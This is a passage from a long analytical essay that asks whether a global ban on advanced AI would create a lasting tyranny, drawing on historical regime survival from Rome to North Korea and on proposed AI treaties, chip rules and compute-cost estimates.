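Caplan regards succession as the weak point of tyranny. Chinese emperors had a partial remedy that didn't depend on ignorance of the outside world. Nearly half of them named a crown prince, and those who did were 64% less likely to be deposed. Ambitious ministers could plan for careers under the next ruler, and the crown prince could wait to inherit the throne instead of seizing it, though some princes still tried to seize it.

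Chinese emperors became safer over time. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned web page that uses Wang's data, shows the chance that elites would depose a Chinese ruler falling from about 55% to 20% between 1000 and 1800. In Europe it stayed between 30% and 45%. Wang thinks that emperors gained this safety by weakening the state. Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* calls this trade-off a "sovereign dilemma", because emperors ruled longer when the state was weak. From the Song dynasty onward, emperors kept the elite divided and local. In VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, Wang writes that, as a result, powerful families ran their own districts and resisted higher central taxes.

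He concludes that imperial China fell because its rulers had crippled the state, and that Western intrusion and internal rebellion only exposed the weakness. This reasonably explains why the country could not respond, but the explanation still depends on there being a challenger. A ruler with no foreign rivals could keep the state weak to secure his throne at much less risk, as long as he could put down rebels at home.

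### Japan behind closed ports

Tokugawa Japan fits the argument better than Rome or China. The Tokugawa family took power as shoguns, or military rulers, in 1603. In 1635 they banned Japanese people from going abroad, or returning from abroad, on pain of death. By 1641 the only Europeans in the country were Dutch merchants on a small island in Nagasaki harbour. The closure was never complete, since Chinese merchants also came to Nagasaki and some trade with Korea continued. The Dutch supplied regular reports of world events, so officials knew about Britain's defeat of China in 1842, but most of their subjects knew very little about events abroad.

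After crushing a revolt at Shimabara in 1638, Japan's shoguns faced no serious armed threat for more than two hundred years. In 1853 an American squadron arrived and demanded that the country open its ports. Fifteen years later, samurai from rival domains, armed partly with imported weapons, overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. They had accused it of giving way to foreigners.

The timing is striking, but the leaders of the revolt did not begin by envying life in a freer country, and many of them wanted to drive the foreigners out. The foreigners' arrival hurt the shogun because it showed his subjects that he could not defend them. He was also short of money. In 1837, sixteen years before the Americans came, a former police official had led a rising in Osaka during a famine.

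Closure may not fully explain the long peace, either. The shoguns made regional lords spend every other year in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, which would have discouraged rebellion in an open country too. The peace may also have lasted partly by luck. If a regime has a constant one-in-70 chance of ending each year, the average rate for Chinese dynasties, it has about a one-in-twenty chance of lasting the 214 years from 1639 to 1853. We would expect two or three of 49 such regimes to last that long.

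### Kant's prediction

Immanuel Kant expected a universal monarchy to be tyrannical and to fall. In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred a world of separate states, even though they would always be at risk of war. He reasoned that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that "falls into anarchy after stifling the seeds of the good". He thought differences of language and religion would keep any ruler from establishing one.

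Gibbon's successors agree with Kant about the despotism but disagree about what follows. Kleingeld (2004), in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, links Kant's fear of despotism to a state of states created by coercion, so Kant was not necessarily predicting despotism in a union that states joined willingly.

China's weak late dynasties look rather like what Kant had in mind. Some evidence also suggests that premodern states grew frailer with age. *The vulnerability of aging states*, by Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, applied methods for studying human lifespans to 324 states spanning five thousand years. The risk that a state would end rose during its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed some to persist for millennia. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Kohler, an archaeologist on the project, says that droughts and other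 disasters are often only triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether it collapses.

The rising risk supports Kant, but the levelling off suggests that an old tyranny does not keep becoming more likely to fall as it ages. Most of these states had neighbours, and conquest ended some of them, so the pattern might be different in a world with only one state.

Anarchy need not lead to freedom, and in China it repeatedly led to another empire. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) models the transport links of the Roman and Chinese empires and removes the slowest ones step by step. When only links of a day's journey or less remain, the Chinese network breaks into small pieces, but a large part of the Roman one stays connected. China should therefore have been harder to hold together, yet it was repeatedly reunified, while the Mediterranean never was after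 the fifth century. A universal monarchy that collapsed and re-formed would not be permanent, but people could still spend most of their history under it.

Kant's mechanism also depended on distance. A governor three weeks' ride from the capital could ignore an order or hide a failure. This is much harder when his superiors can telephone him.

### Whether division kept Europe freer

David Hume made the case for division in a 1742 essay, half a century before Kant. He argued that large governments tend to become absolute because people elsewhere do not notice an act of violence in a distant province. Even if every province is discontented, each is ignorant of the others and afraid to rebel first. He also argued that small neighbouring states check one another's intellectual authority, because their jealousy keeps them "from receiving too lightly the law from each other" in taste and reasoning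 (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences*, 2022).

Emigration was part of this. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, well over 100,000 French Protestants escaped to the Dutch Republic, England, Prussia and elsewhere. A single ruler of all Europe could have closed all of those refuges to them.

The economic historian Eric Jones later linked Europe's development to its competing states. Kuperman (2010) notes in *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* that Jones did not think geography alone had produced them. Walter Scheidel gave the argument its boldest form in *Escape from Rome* (2019). According to Stanford University's summary (2019), rival political, military, economic and religious groups had to fight, bargain and compromise after the empire fell. Scheidel writes in Rorotoko that this caused great suffering in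 Europe and around the world. He still thinks Rome's fall may have been the best thing that ever happened to humanity, because elsewhere empires fell and then rose again.

*The Great Escape* (Turchin, 2020) explains why competition might restrain a despot. Rulers want absolute power, nobles want to keep their money, and commoners want to avoid taxes and military service. If a dangerous enemy is next door, they have to compromise, because states whose people cannot cooperate disappear and the survivors copy whatever works. Turchin's example of a state that failed is Poland-Lithuania, which its neighbours divided among themselves in the eighteenth century.

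That example counts against the idea that competition favours freedom. Poland-Lithuania had an elected king and a parliament that could defy him, at least on behalf of the nobility. The monarchs of Russia, Prussia and Austria, who partitioned it, had far fewer limits on their power. War selects for states that can raise armies, and freedom only sometimes helps with that. China's age of competing kingdoms produced Confucianism and Taoism, but also the Qin, which built its system of conscription and punishment to win.

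Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, find another drawback of political division. Unified China taxed its people less than Europe's states did, and its population grew faster in peacetime, though it was more vulnerable to occasional disasters. According to *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (2020), their model also implies that a bigger foreign threat makes rebellion less likely. So the foreign rivals that, on Scheidel's account, forced rulers to bargain may also have protected some of them from rebellion.

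Critics also doubt how much one continent's history can prove. Turchin accepts that Europe was more divided than China, but points out that Charlemagne, Napoleon and Hitler each unified large parts of it, while China was once divided for three centuries. Other writers credit Europe's rise to English coal, access to the Americas or unusual marriage customs. Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) objects that the world's regions constantly influenced one another, which makes it hard to pick out the crucial factor. Southern India and Southeast Asia also went without lasting large empires, but nobody credits them with inventing modern representative government. Europe's division probably left places where liberty could survive, but division did not always create liberty.

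### Three states and no outside

The three super-states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) are a fictional test of whether having several states is enough to keep tyrannies under pressure. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia are at war, but none can conquer another. Ordinary citizens of Oceania never see anyone from the other two states except prisoners of war, and the Party forbids them to learn foreign languages. The three official philosophies have different names, but life is much the same under all of them. According to a treatise within the novel, permanent peace would change nothing, because each state would still be free from "the sobering influence of external danger".

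The treatise lists four ways in which a ruling group can fall:

1. Foreigners conquer it.
2. It governs so badly that the masses revolt.
3. It allows a strong and discontented middle group to form.
4. It loses its self-confidence and its will to govern.

Orwell adds that all four causes of a ruling group's fall are usually present to some degree, and that the rulers' own attitude decides whether they fall. Nobody can conquer Oceania, and its masses do not revolt because, without standards of comparison, "they never even become aware that they are oppressed". The remaining dangers are ambitious people with too little power and doubters inside the Party.

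Those people brought down most of the Chinese emperors who lost their thrones, and they don't need a foreign country to become dangerous. Oceania lasts because its Thought Police catch them. Caplan concedes, in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, that the Thought Police are implausibly efficient. But he adds that communist states really were good at what they cared about, such as secret policing and guarding borders.

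Orwell's claim about comparison is too strong. The Qin conscripts did not need a freer neighbour to know they were badly off. People can also compare their lives with the past, with what their rulers promised, or with how their rulers live. Winston Smith, the novel's hero, feels that cold, dirt and bad food cannot be the natural order of things, though he can barely remember anything better. A more modest claim, which fits the Roman senators of AD 41, is that people with no example to follow may know they are suffering but have little idea what to build instead.

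Contact with equally oppressed foreigners would expose lies about the enemy, but nobody would see a better way to live. On Econlib, Caplan doubts that such contact would seriously endanger Orwell's Oceania, and attributes the ban on it to the leaders' paranoia.

### What the old empires could not do

Orwell also gives a reason to distrust the historical cases. He writes that no earlier government could keep its citizens under constant surveillance. Qin officials kept registers of households and held neighbours responsible for one another's crimes, but they could not listen to conscripts' conversations. A modern tyranny could hear much more, so the speed of the Qin's fall is weak evidence about how soon a modern one would end. The cases are also very few, and none of the regimes was truly global, so they cannot settle whether a dictatorship would itself need advanced AI to last indefinitely.

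People in most of the old empires could also flee to places beyond their rulers' reach, but those refuges have since disappeared. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott describes the highlands of Southeast Asia and southern China as a refuge from the states in the valleys. For some two thousand years, he argues, people fled there from taxes, conscription and slavery. They grew root crops, which were harder for tax collectors to seize than grain, and lived on slopes that armies could not easily climb. They did not need another country to admit them. Some historians think Scott exaggerates how many hill people were fugitives. Scott himself says his account stops applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones let governments reach the hills. Even an emperor without foreign rivals could lose peasants this way, a risk that would be much smaller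 for a world government today.

### North Korea's free neighbour

Unlike the Qin, North Korea has a free and rich neighbour, yet it has survived. Founded in 1948, it has already lasted longer than the Soviet Union did. South Korea is vastly richer, has been a democracy since the late 1980s and treats people from the North as its own citizens. West Germany treated East Germans in much the same way, and millions of them left, but only about 34,000 North Koreans have reached the South since the Korean War ended in 1953.

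The main difference is how hard and dangerous it is to leave. Mines and soldiers block the direct route, so most people go through China, which sends back those it catches. The North Korean government also punishes relatives who stay behind. China's role resembles that of the client kings Gibbon describes, who returned fugitives to Rome.

By most estimates, a famine in the 1990s killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, but it did not set off a revolt. South Korea cannot easily use force against a government with nuclear weapons. Chinese troops saved the regime from defeat in 1950, and Chinese trade still supports it.

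Family succession may matter too. In the exchange on Bet On It, the reader KevinDC suggests that a ruling family can pick successors as brutal as the founder. John Alcorn replies that brutality might skip a generation, and that a family offers few candidates. Caplan expects hereditary dictators to be the most likely to give up power peacefully, but the Kims are in their third generation and show no sign of doing so.

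### What the outside must be

Another country can put all three pressures on a tyranny only if it meets four conditions. It must be freer, or it offers nothing to envy and little reason to move. People under the tyranny must know about it. They must be able to get there and be let in. It must also be independent enough to refuse when the tyrant demands his fugitives back.

| Regime | Was a neighbour freer? | Did subjects know about it? | Could they reach it? | Was it unconquered? |
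|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome at its height | No | Yes, Parthia | Rarely | Yes |
| Tokugawa Japan | Some distant countries were | Mostly officials and scholars | No | Yes |
| Orwell's Oceania | No | Only through propaganda | No | Yes |
| North Korea | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Yes |
| East Germany | Yes | Yes | Until 1961, and again in 1989 | Yes |

The three pressures depend on different conditions. Emigration requires a place that people can reach and that will not hand them back. Outside comparison requires a freer place that people know about, even if they cannot get there. Foreign defeat requires only an independent state that is strong enough to attack. That state need not be free, since Vietnam was not a democracy when it drove out Pol Pot.

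The number of states is therefore a poor measure of how exposed a tyranny is to outside pressure. Orwell's three super-states enclose their subjects almost as completely as a single world state would, whereas millions of East Germans left for one freer neighbour, West Germany, before the Wall went up.

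## What a global AI-prevention body would control, and what it would leave to states

According to the fourth premise, an AI-prevention body would be an authority over the whole world, or would become one. Several researchers have written detailed proposals for such a body, which mostly settle whether it would have that authority from the start. Whether it would acquire it later depends mainly on how cheap it becomes to train a dangerous AI system.

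### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest legal text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, so their draft is a fair test of Thiel's claim that people like Yudkowsky want a world government. The draft would forbid anyone to build artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades.

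The body's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could dismiss. In an emergency, the director-general could change some rules alone, but only for thirty days. Other members could suggest amendments to the treaty, but only the Council would decide on them. The Council's members would pay for the body, which would have no power to tax.

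The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so when Scher and colleagues wrote, the ceiling was already below the training compute of some leading models. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale.

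Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a registered building that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips. The Technical Body would follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre and approve every later transfer.

The rules on research would affect ordinary life the most. Governments would ban or monitor work that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Each would need an agency to warn researchers and punish offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the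 leading AI companies and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The body would have no soldiers. Member states would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans against a violator, whether or not it had signed the treaty. As a last resort they could seize its chips, sabotage its project with a cyberattack or bomb a data centre. Each state would decide for itself whether to attack, and the Council would review any attack afterwards.

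Members could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. The two would depend heavily on their own intelligence services to check on each other. A smaller country would have no such veto. It could escape a decision that Washington and Beijing had both approved only by withdrawing, and it would then lose all its large chip clusters.

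### What the draft leaves to governments

Under this treaty, a member state would keep its army, police, borders and courts, and would still decide who its citizens were and whether they could vote. Newspapers could attack the ban, though they could not print a forbidden training method. The new body would have authority only over large clusters of AI chips and one area of research, and even there it would need governments to carry out its decisions, so the treaty as written clearly would not create a world state.

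The body's powers might still grow over time, and the draft would let them grow a long way without a new treaty. The Council could amend the treaty for every member without the others having to ratify the change. The Technical Body could redraw the boundaries of forbidden research, subject to a veto by either Council member. The draft's definition of AI is also very broad, and Scher and colleagues accept that it needs narrowing to exclude spellcheckers. But Washington and Beijing would both have to accept each lasting extension, and while they remain rivals, neither is likely to welcome new powers that the other could use against it.

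The draft concentrates on training because, when it was written in August 2025, it was not clear that using existing AI systems could bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well, with more invasive measures. AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code and do a growing share of their research, so a treaty signed today would probably have to monitor some of what people ask AI to do.

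### Lighter and heavier designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes much less. Each country would regulate its own AI companies, and an international agency would check the national rules. A country could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its rules.

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concentrates on how a ban should end. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified what members had to achieve before the whole treaty would lapse. Finke recommends a five-year limit on the size of training runs, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

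A short term gives a body less time to accumulate power, but governments don't always keep to short terms. Barnett gives the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was meant to last three months and became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

Ending a ban could carry its own risk. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift a ban once they had set up a globally monitored project to develop AI. Finke warns that such a project, if successful, could become powerful compared with any member state. It might therefore be more likely than the body that enforced the ban to grow into a world state.

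In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the two governments would trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could audit. They would then raise the permitted level of AI together, year by year. Other countries would follow the rules in return for a share of the benefits, but would have little say.

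Plan A would restrict research less than the draft treaty would. Regulators would ban the most dangerous methods, but companies would have to publish their other research. But the plan would intrude much more on how people use AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that taps on the data centres' cables would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost everything people do with AI. The plan promises that some consumer services will keep no record of what users type. By the critique's figures, the plan would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing with this guarantee, 100 million with a partial one, and 100 billion with none, so the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total allowance.

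One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with far more private use of AI. Another commenter asked why China would agree to a version with privacy protections when it could have the same plan without them. This is hard to answer because the plan's verification is designed to catch governments that secretly train AI, not governments that read their citizens' messages.

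Séb Krier, a critic who used to work for the British government, also argues that the plan hands states the tools of deep repression. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project answers that the American government can already look inside data centres and take over AI companies if it wants to. It adds that the taps would spread power, because foreign governments and the public would see what only Washington can see now. This is a reasonable reply about research but a weaker one about private conversations, because people are no safer when a second government can read them.

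In its final stage, Plan A would also take part of the final command of force away from governments, which the draft treaty never does. Once researchers were certain that AI systems were trustworthy, around 2040, governments would give these systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", including control of nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse to launch a missile. Plan A also lets the world go on building advanced AI, so it would not stop governments from acquiring the obedient machines that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

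Nick Bostrom imagined the most intrusive design in his essay on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He was considering technologies so cheap and destructive that a single person could use one to devastate civilisation. Everyone would have to wear a "freedom tag" at all times, a collar with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers for analysis. If the computers detected anything suspicious, an officer would watch the feed and could send a drone or the police.

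| Design | What it watches | Who decides | Government functions it takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency that certifies national rules | National AI rules and chip imports | Mostly national regulators | Very few |
| Five-year limit | Size of training runs | Member states together | Part of AI regulation |
| 2025 draft treaty | Chips, large training runs, AI research | United States and China | AI regulation and some control of science |
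| Plan A | Chips, AI research, most uses of AI | United States and China, by bargaining | AI regulation, part of economic policy, later nuclear command |
| Freedom tags | Everything people do and say | A world authority | Policing of everyone |

Only the last of these is a tyranny almost by design. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether a ban that began with the arrangements near the top of the table would have to adopt those further down.

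### Barnett's argument that a lasting ban needs a police state

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argues that a long ban would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join. He reasons that a country that cheated by developing advanced AI while others held back might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments can't even get rid of tax havens, he points out, and those earn far less by defying everyone else.

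Barnett then argues that cheating would keep getting cheaper. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on hardware made computing eleven times as expensive, the same trend would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Algorithms improve even faster, and much of that progress comes from small experiments and freely shared papers. To stop that progress, governments would have to police what people publish and say. Barnett thinks that after a few decades only a global police state could maintain the ban, though he says he is uncertain.

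The tax-haven comparison is weaker than it looks. A tax haven costs other countries money. A country building superintelligence would, if the ban's supporters are right, put everyone's lives at risk, including its own people's. Suppose a government believes that cheating will end in disaster with probability *p* and will otherwise bring a gain *G*. If disaster would cost it *L* and it expects punishment worth *S*, cheating pays only when

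(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL* + *S*.

If disaster is twenty times as bad as the gain is good, and there is no punishment, cheating is worthwhile only if the government puts the probability of disaster, *p*, below about 5%. Governments that take the danger seriously would therefore mostly restrain themselves. But a ban has to stop every capable government, including any that thinks the danger is 1%. Punishment, *S*, would have to deter those governments. Sanctions and air strikes can raise *S* without a world government, although they would be much harder to use against a country with nuclear weapons.

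### How long chip rules could stay ordinary

Barnett's second argument, about falling costs, is harder to answer. Alexander responds to a more recent version in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections, much as the United States already requires of makers and sellers of addictive medicines. He guesses that this would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation, and would barely affect anyone else. He points out that the Trump administration imposed rules in January 2026 requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identity and security, and that almost nobody noticed.

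He also doubts that people could get round the rules with ordinary devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking together 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but if production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might tax them or require chips that cannot train AI.

This reply works only while dangerous AI needs enormous amounts of computing. The draft treaty would restrict research to keep it that way. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough for dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

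A short calculation shows how much depends on the research ban. Sixteen H100s, the most a person could own without registering them, would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous system now needs *D* FLOP, and better algorithms divide that by *r* each year. The number of years until an unregistered cluster could train the system in two years is

*T* = log(*D* / 10^24) / log *r*.

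Nobody knows *D*. For illustration, take 10^27 FLOP and assume that chips stop improving.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until an unregistered cluster is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times, the historical rate | 6 |
| 1.5 times | 17 |
| 1.2 times | 38 |
| 1.1 times | 72 |

With no limits on research, chip rules of this kind would last about six years. Halving the permitted cluster to eight chips would add less than eight months. A research ban that slowed efficiency gains to a factor of 1.2 a year would make the original rules last about 38 years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Even under the research ban, another discovery that size would shorten the 38 years by almost 11.

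Barnett gives a reason to think such discoveries are possible. Using Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he calculates that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. That is the treaty's ceiling, and sixteen unregistered chips could perform that much computing in two years.

If training becomes that cheap, Alexander's comparison with ordinary industrial regulation fails first, because regulators can no longer rely on a few factories and large data centres. Alexander concedes that once university-grade hardware is enough, the two powers could no longer make a deal that did not depend on trust, and that preventing this entirely might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or slower economic growth. Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two, before the problem becomes pressing. The treaty's research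 limits would hold for longer, but they would also fail once somebody found and spread a cheap enough method. Scher and colleagues admit that a search for an entirely different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

Some supporters of a ban already want stricter rules for this reason. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed letting only researchers with security clearances learn advanced methods, and punishing those who passed them on. Ideally, he would also make it illegal to train new AI researchers. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but said he was open to stronger measures if there were political support and a way to reduce that harm. The exchange is some evidence, though not much, for Barnett's slide towards heavier control.

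Still, Barnett shows only what a ban would need in order to last. Governments might let it fail, as Washington and Moscow let their last nuclear arms treaty, New START, expire in 2026. Moving from inspecting data centres to tagging every citizen would require the American and Chinese governments to agree on an immense new system and impose it on dozens of countries with their own armies. The ban seems at least as likely to collapse as to expand in this way. Its collapse might be disastrous if the fears about AI are right, but it would not produce a world tyranny. The risk of this expansion would be greatest if AI were cheap enough to build anywhere and a recent catastrophe had convinced most governments to stop it by any means.

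### Whether an unrestrained race would be worse

Scher and colleagues accept that people could misuse parts of their treaty for authoritarian ends, but they argue that the present race is more dangerous. They expect that on the current path a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that between one and ten people might control it. If it obeyed them, they could gain unrivalled economic and military power and keep it permanently. Alexander similarly expects that the winning company and the most ambitious parts of its government will gradually merge, or that one will seize control of the other.

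Scher and colleagues' pessimism about controlling superintelligence weakens this answer. A race would lead to a lasting human tyranny only if people could control the superintelligence it produced and used it to set one up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that those in control would do so. The risk of tyranny from the race is then 40% if the chance of control is 80%, but only 5% if the chance of control is 10%. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone is on course to control superintelligence, so in their view the race is more likely to end in human extinction than in human dictatorship. That makes the overall case for a ban stronger, but it weakens the argument that a ban would reduce the risk of tyranny.

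Control might also not end up with so few people. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With such a small lead, the winner might have rivals unless its AI suddenly improved very fast. A ban would also only postpone the problem, since somebody would still have to control superintelligence after the ban ended. Scher and colleagues reply that the delay would give governments time to build institutions that could share that power. This is plausible, but only if governments used the time well, and in the meantime a two-member council would be the most powerful institution in the field.

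For people who think superintelligence is both close and controllable, then, the comparison favours a ban, even one with some risk of becoming oppressive. Light inspection and heavy surveillance would both stop the race for as long as they worked, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer heavy surveillance.

### Where diplomacy stands

In December 2026, no treaty limited AI training. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen the month before. As Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither statement mentioned a ceiling on training or inspectors in data centres.

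According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer slower development, but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. China's interests are another obstacle. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a joint system that exposed sensitive research and loosened the Communist Party's control. Even in the Plan A scenario, which assumes unusually wise American leadership, a deal does not enter mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029.

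## Which pressures would survive under an AI-prevention body

Suppose that the United States and China overcame these obstacles and signed the 2025 draft treaty, that nearly every other country joined, and that the new body did only what the treaty allows. A Cuban who hated her government could still move to Spain. One country could still go to war with another and overthrow its rulers. South Koreans would still be freer than North Koreans, and people in both countries could still know it. The three outside pressures would work about as well as they do now on most subjects, but on advanced AI they would almost disappear for everyone at once.

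### Leaving a country and leaving the ban

*Exit from the ban* means moving to a place where the AI prohibition does not apply. The Cuban in Spain would still benefit from the other differences between the two countries, but would live under the same ban. As the section on emigration showed, a burden that every country imposes does not affect the decision to move, so the option of leaving does not limit that burden.

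Scher and colleagues could not fix this by exempting a few countries, because the ban would fail if advanced AI could still be developed somewhere. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Most prohibitions can work without covering every country. For example, a country can ban casinos even if its neighbor allows them.

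The treaty would close off refuges by pressuring the countries that offered them, without penalizing people who moved there. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a non-member, and would need the body's permission to sell it any other advanced chip. The draft defines advanced chips so broadly that they include the main processor in practically every recent phone and laptop. A country that stayed outside to shelter AI research could therefore run short of ordinary electronics, harming citizens with no interest in AI.

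Visa bans could also make ordinary emigration harder. The draft lists them among the sanctions that members should try before using force, but it does not specify whom they would cover. Dissidents could still leave if members refused visas only to a violator's ministers, but a ban on all its citizens would keep dissidents out of countries that might have admitted them.

### AI researchers who want to move

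No clause in the treaty stops AI researchers from travelling or emigrating. Its research rules apply to governments, which may not host, supervise or teach prohibited work, no matter where the people involved come from. Scher and colleagues made the list of forbidden help broad so that a company in one country could not hire someone in a second to run chips in a third.

A Chinese researcher who moved to Canada could therefore write whatever she liked about the Communist Party, but she could not run the forbidden experiments there either. The body could track her employer, and American and Chinese officials could interview her. The draft allows a researcher's "home state" to oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct, but it does not define the term. If it means the country she fled, the officials overseeing her interview would be the people she was afraid of.

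The draft also leaves governments free to keep their researchers at home, as China already does for reasons of its own. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls this an informal exit ban without judicial review. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, rules that took effect in July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad.

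In September, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), China added a formal power to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. The lawyer Ning Zhou writes in *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026) that these bans have no fixed time limit, and that officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so might affect national security. Later that month, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), officials began requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get permission to leave too.

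A global ban could loosen these controls or tighten them. China wants to keep its technology away from American rivals, which would matter less if neither country could do frontier research. But a former researcher would still know things that a non-member or a secret project could use, and the easiest way to watch her would be to keep her in the country. Scher and colleagues mention two gentler methods, a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs and a 1992 American law that offered them up to 750 visas. Their treaty would be better if it ruled out confinement, which it could do in a single sentence.

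The draft treaty would require members to offer asylum or similar protection to people who report breaches of it, and to their families, and to provide travel documents and a safe route out. Governments could not imprison these whistleblowers or restrict their movement in retaliation. An engineer who revealed a hidden data centre would clearly qualify. A soldier who revealed that his government had invented an AI threat to justify an attack would probably qualify too, since misusing force would itself breach the treaty. A researcher who argued that the ban was a mistake would not qualify, and if her government punished her for it, she would have to rely on ordinary asylum.

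Even for whistleblowers, the promise would be hard to enforce against the two strongest members, China and the United States. The Executive Council handles mistreatment of whistleblowers and acts only by consensus, so either country could block action over its own conduct. The asylum clause would help most if the whistleblower had already left their country.

### Force that keeps the ban in place

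Nothing in the treaty would stop one country from driving out another's tyrant, as Tanzania drove out Idi Amin. But the ban would deny every country whatever military advantage much better AI might bring, so free countries could not use that advantage to topple a tyranny, nor could a tyranny use it to conquer them.

The treaty would add a new use for foreign force by letting any member attack a project that was trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to announce which facilities it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory, occupy it permanently or use the attack as a pretext for regime change. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

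In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that saving the human race would justify limited military action, or even war if the other country escalated. They expect that such force would seldom be necessary, because even a leader who doubted the danger would hesitate to challenge a coalition of great powers. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

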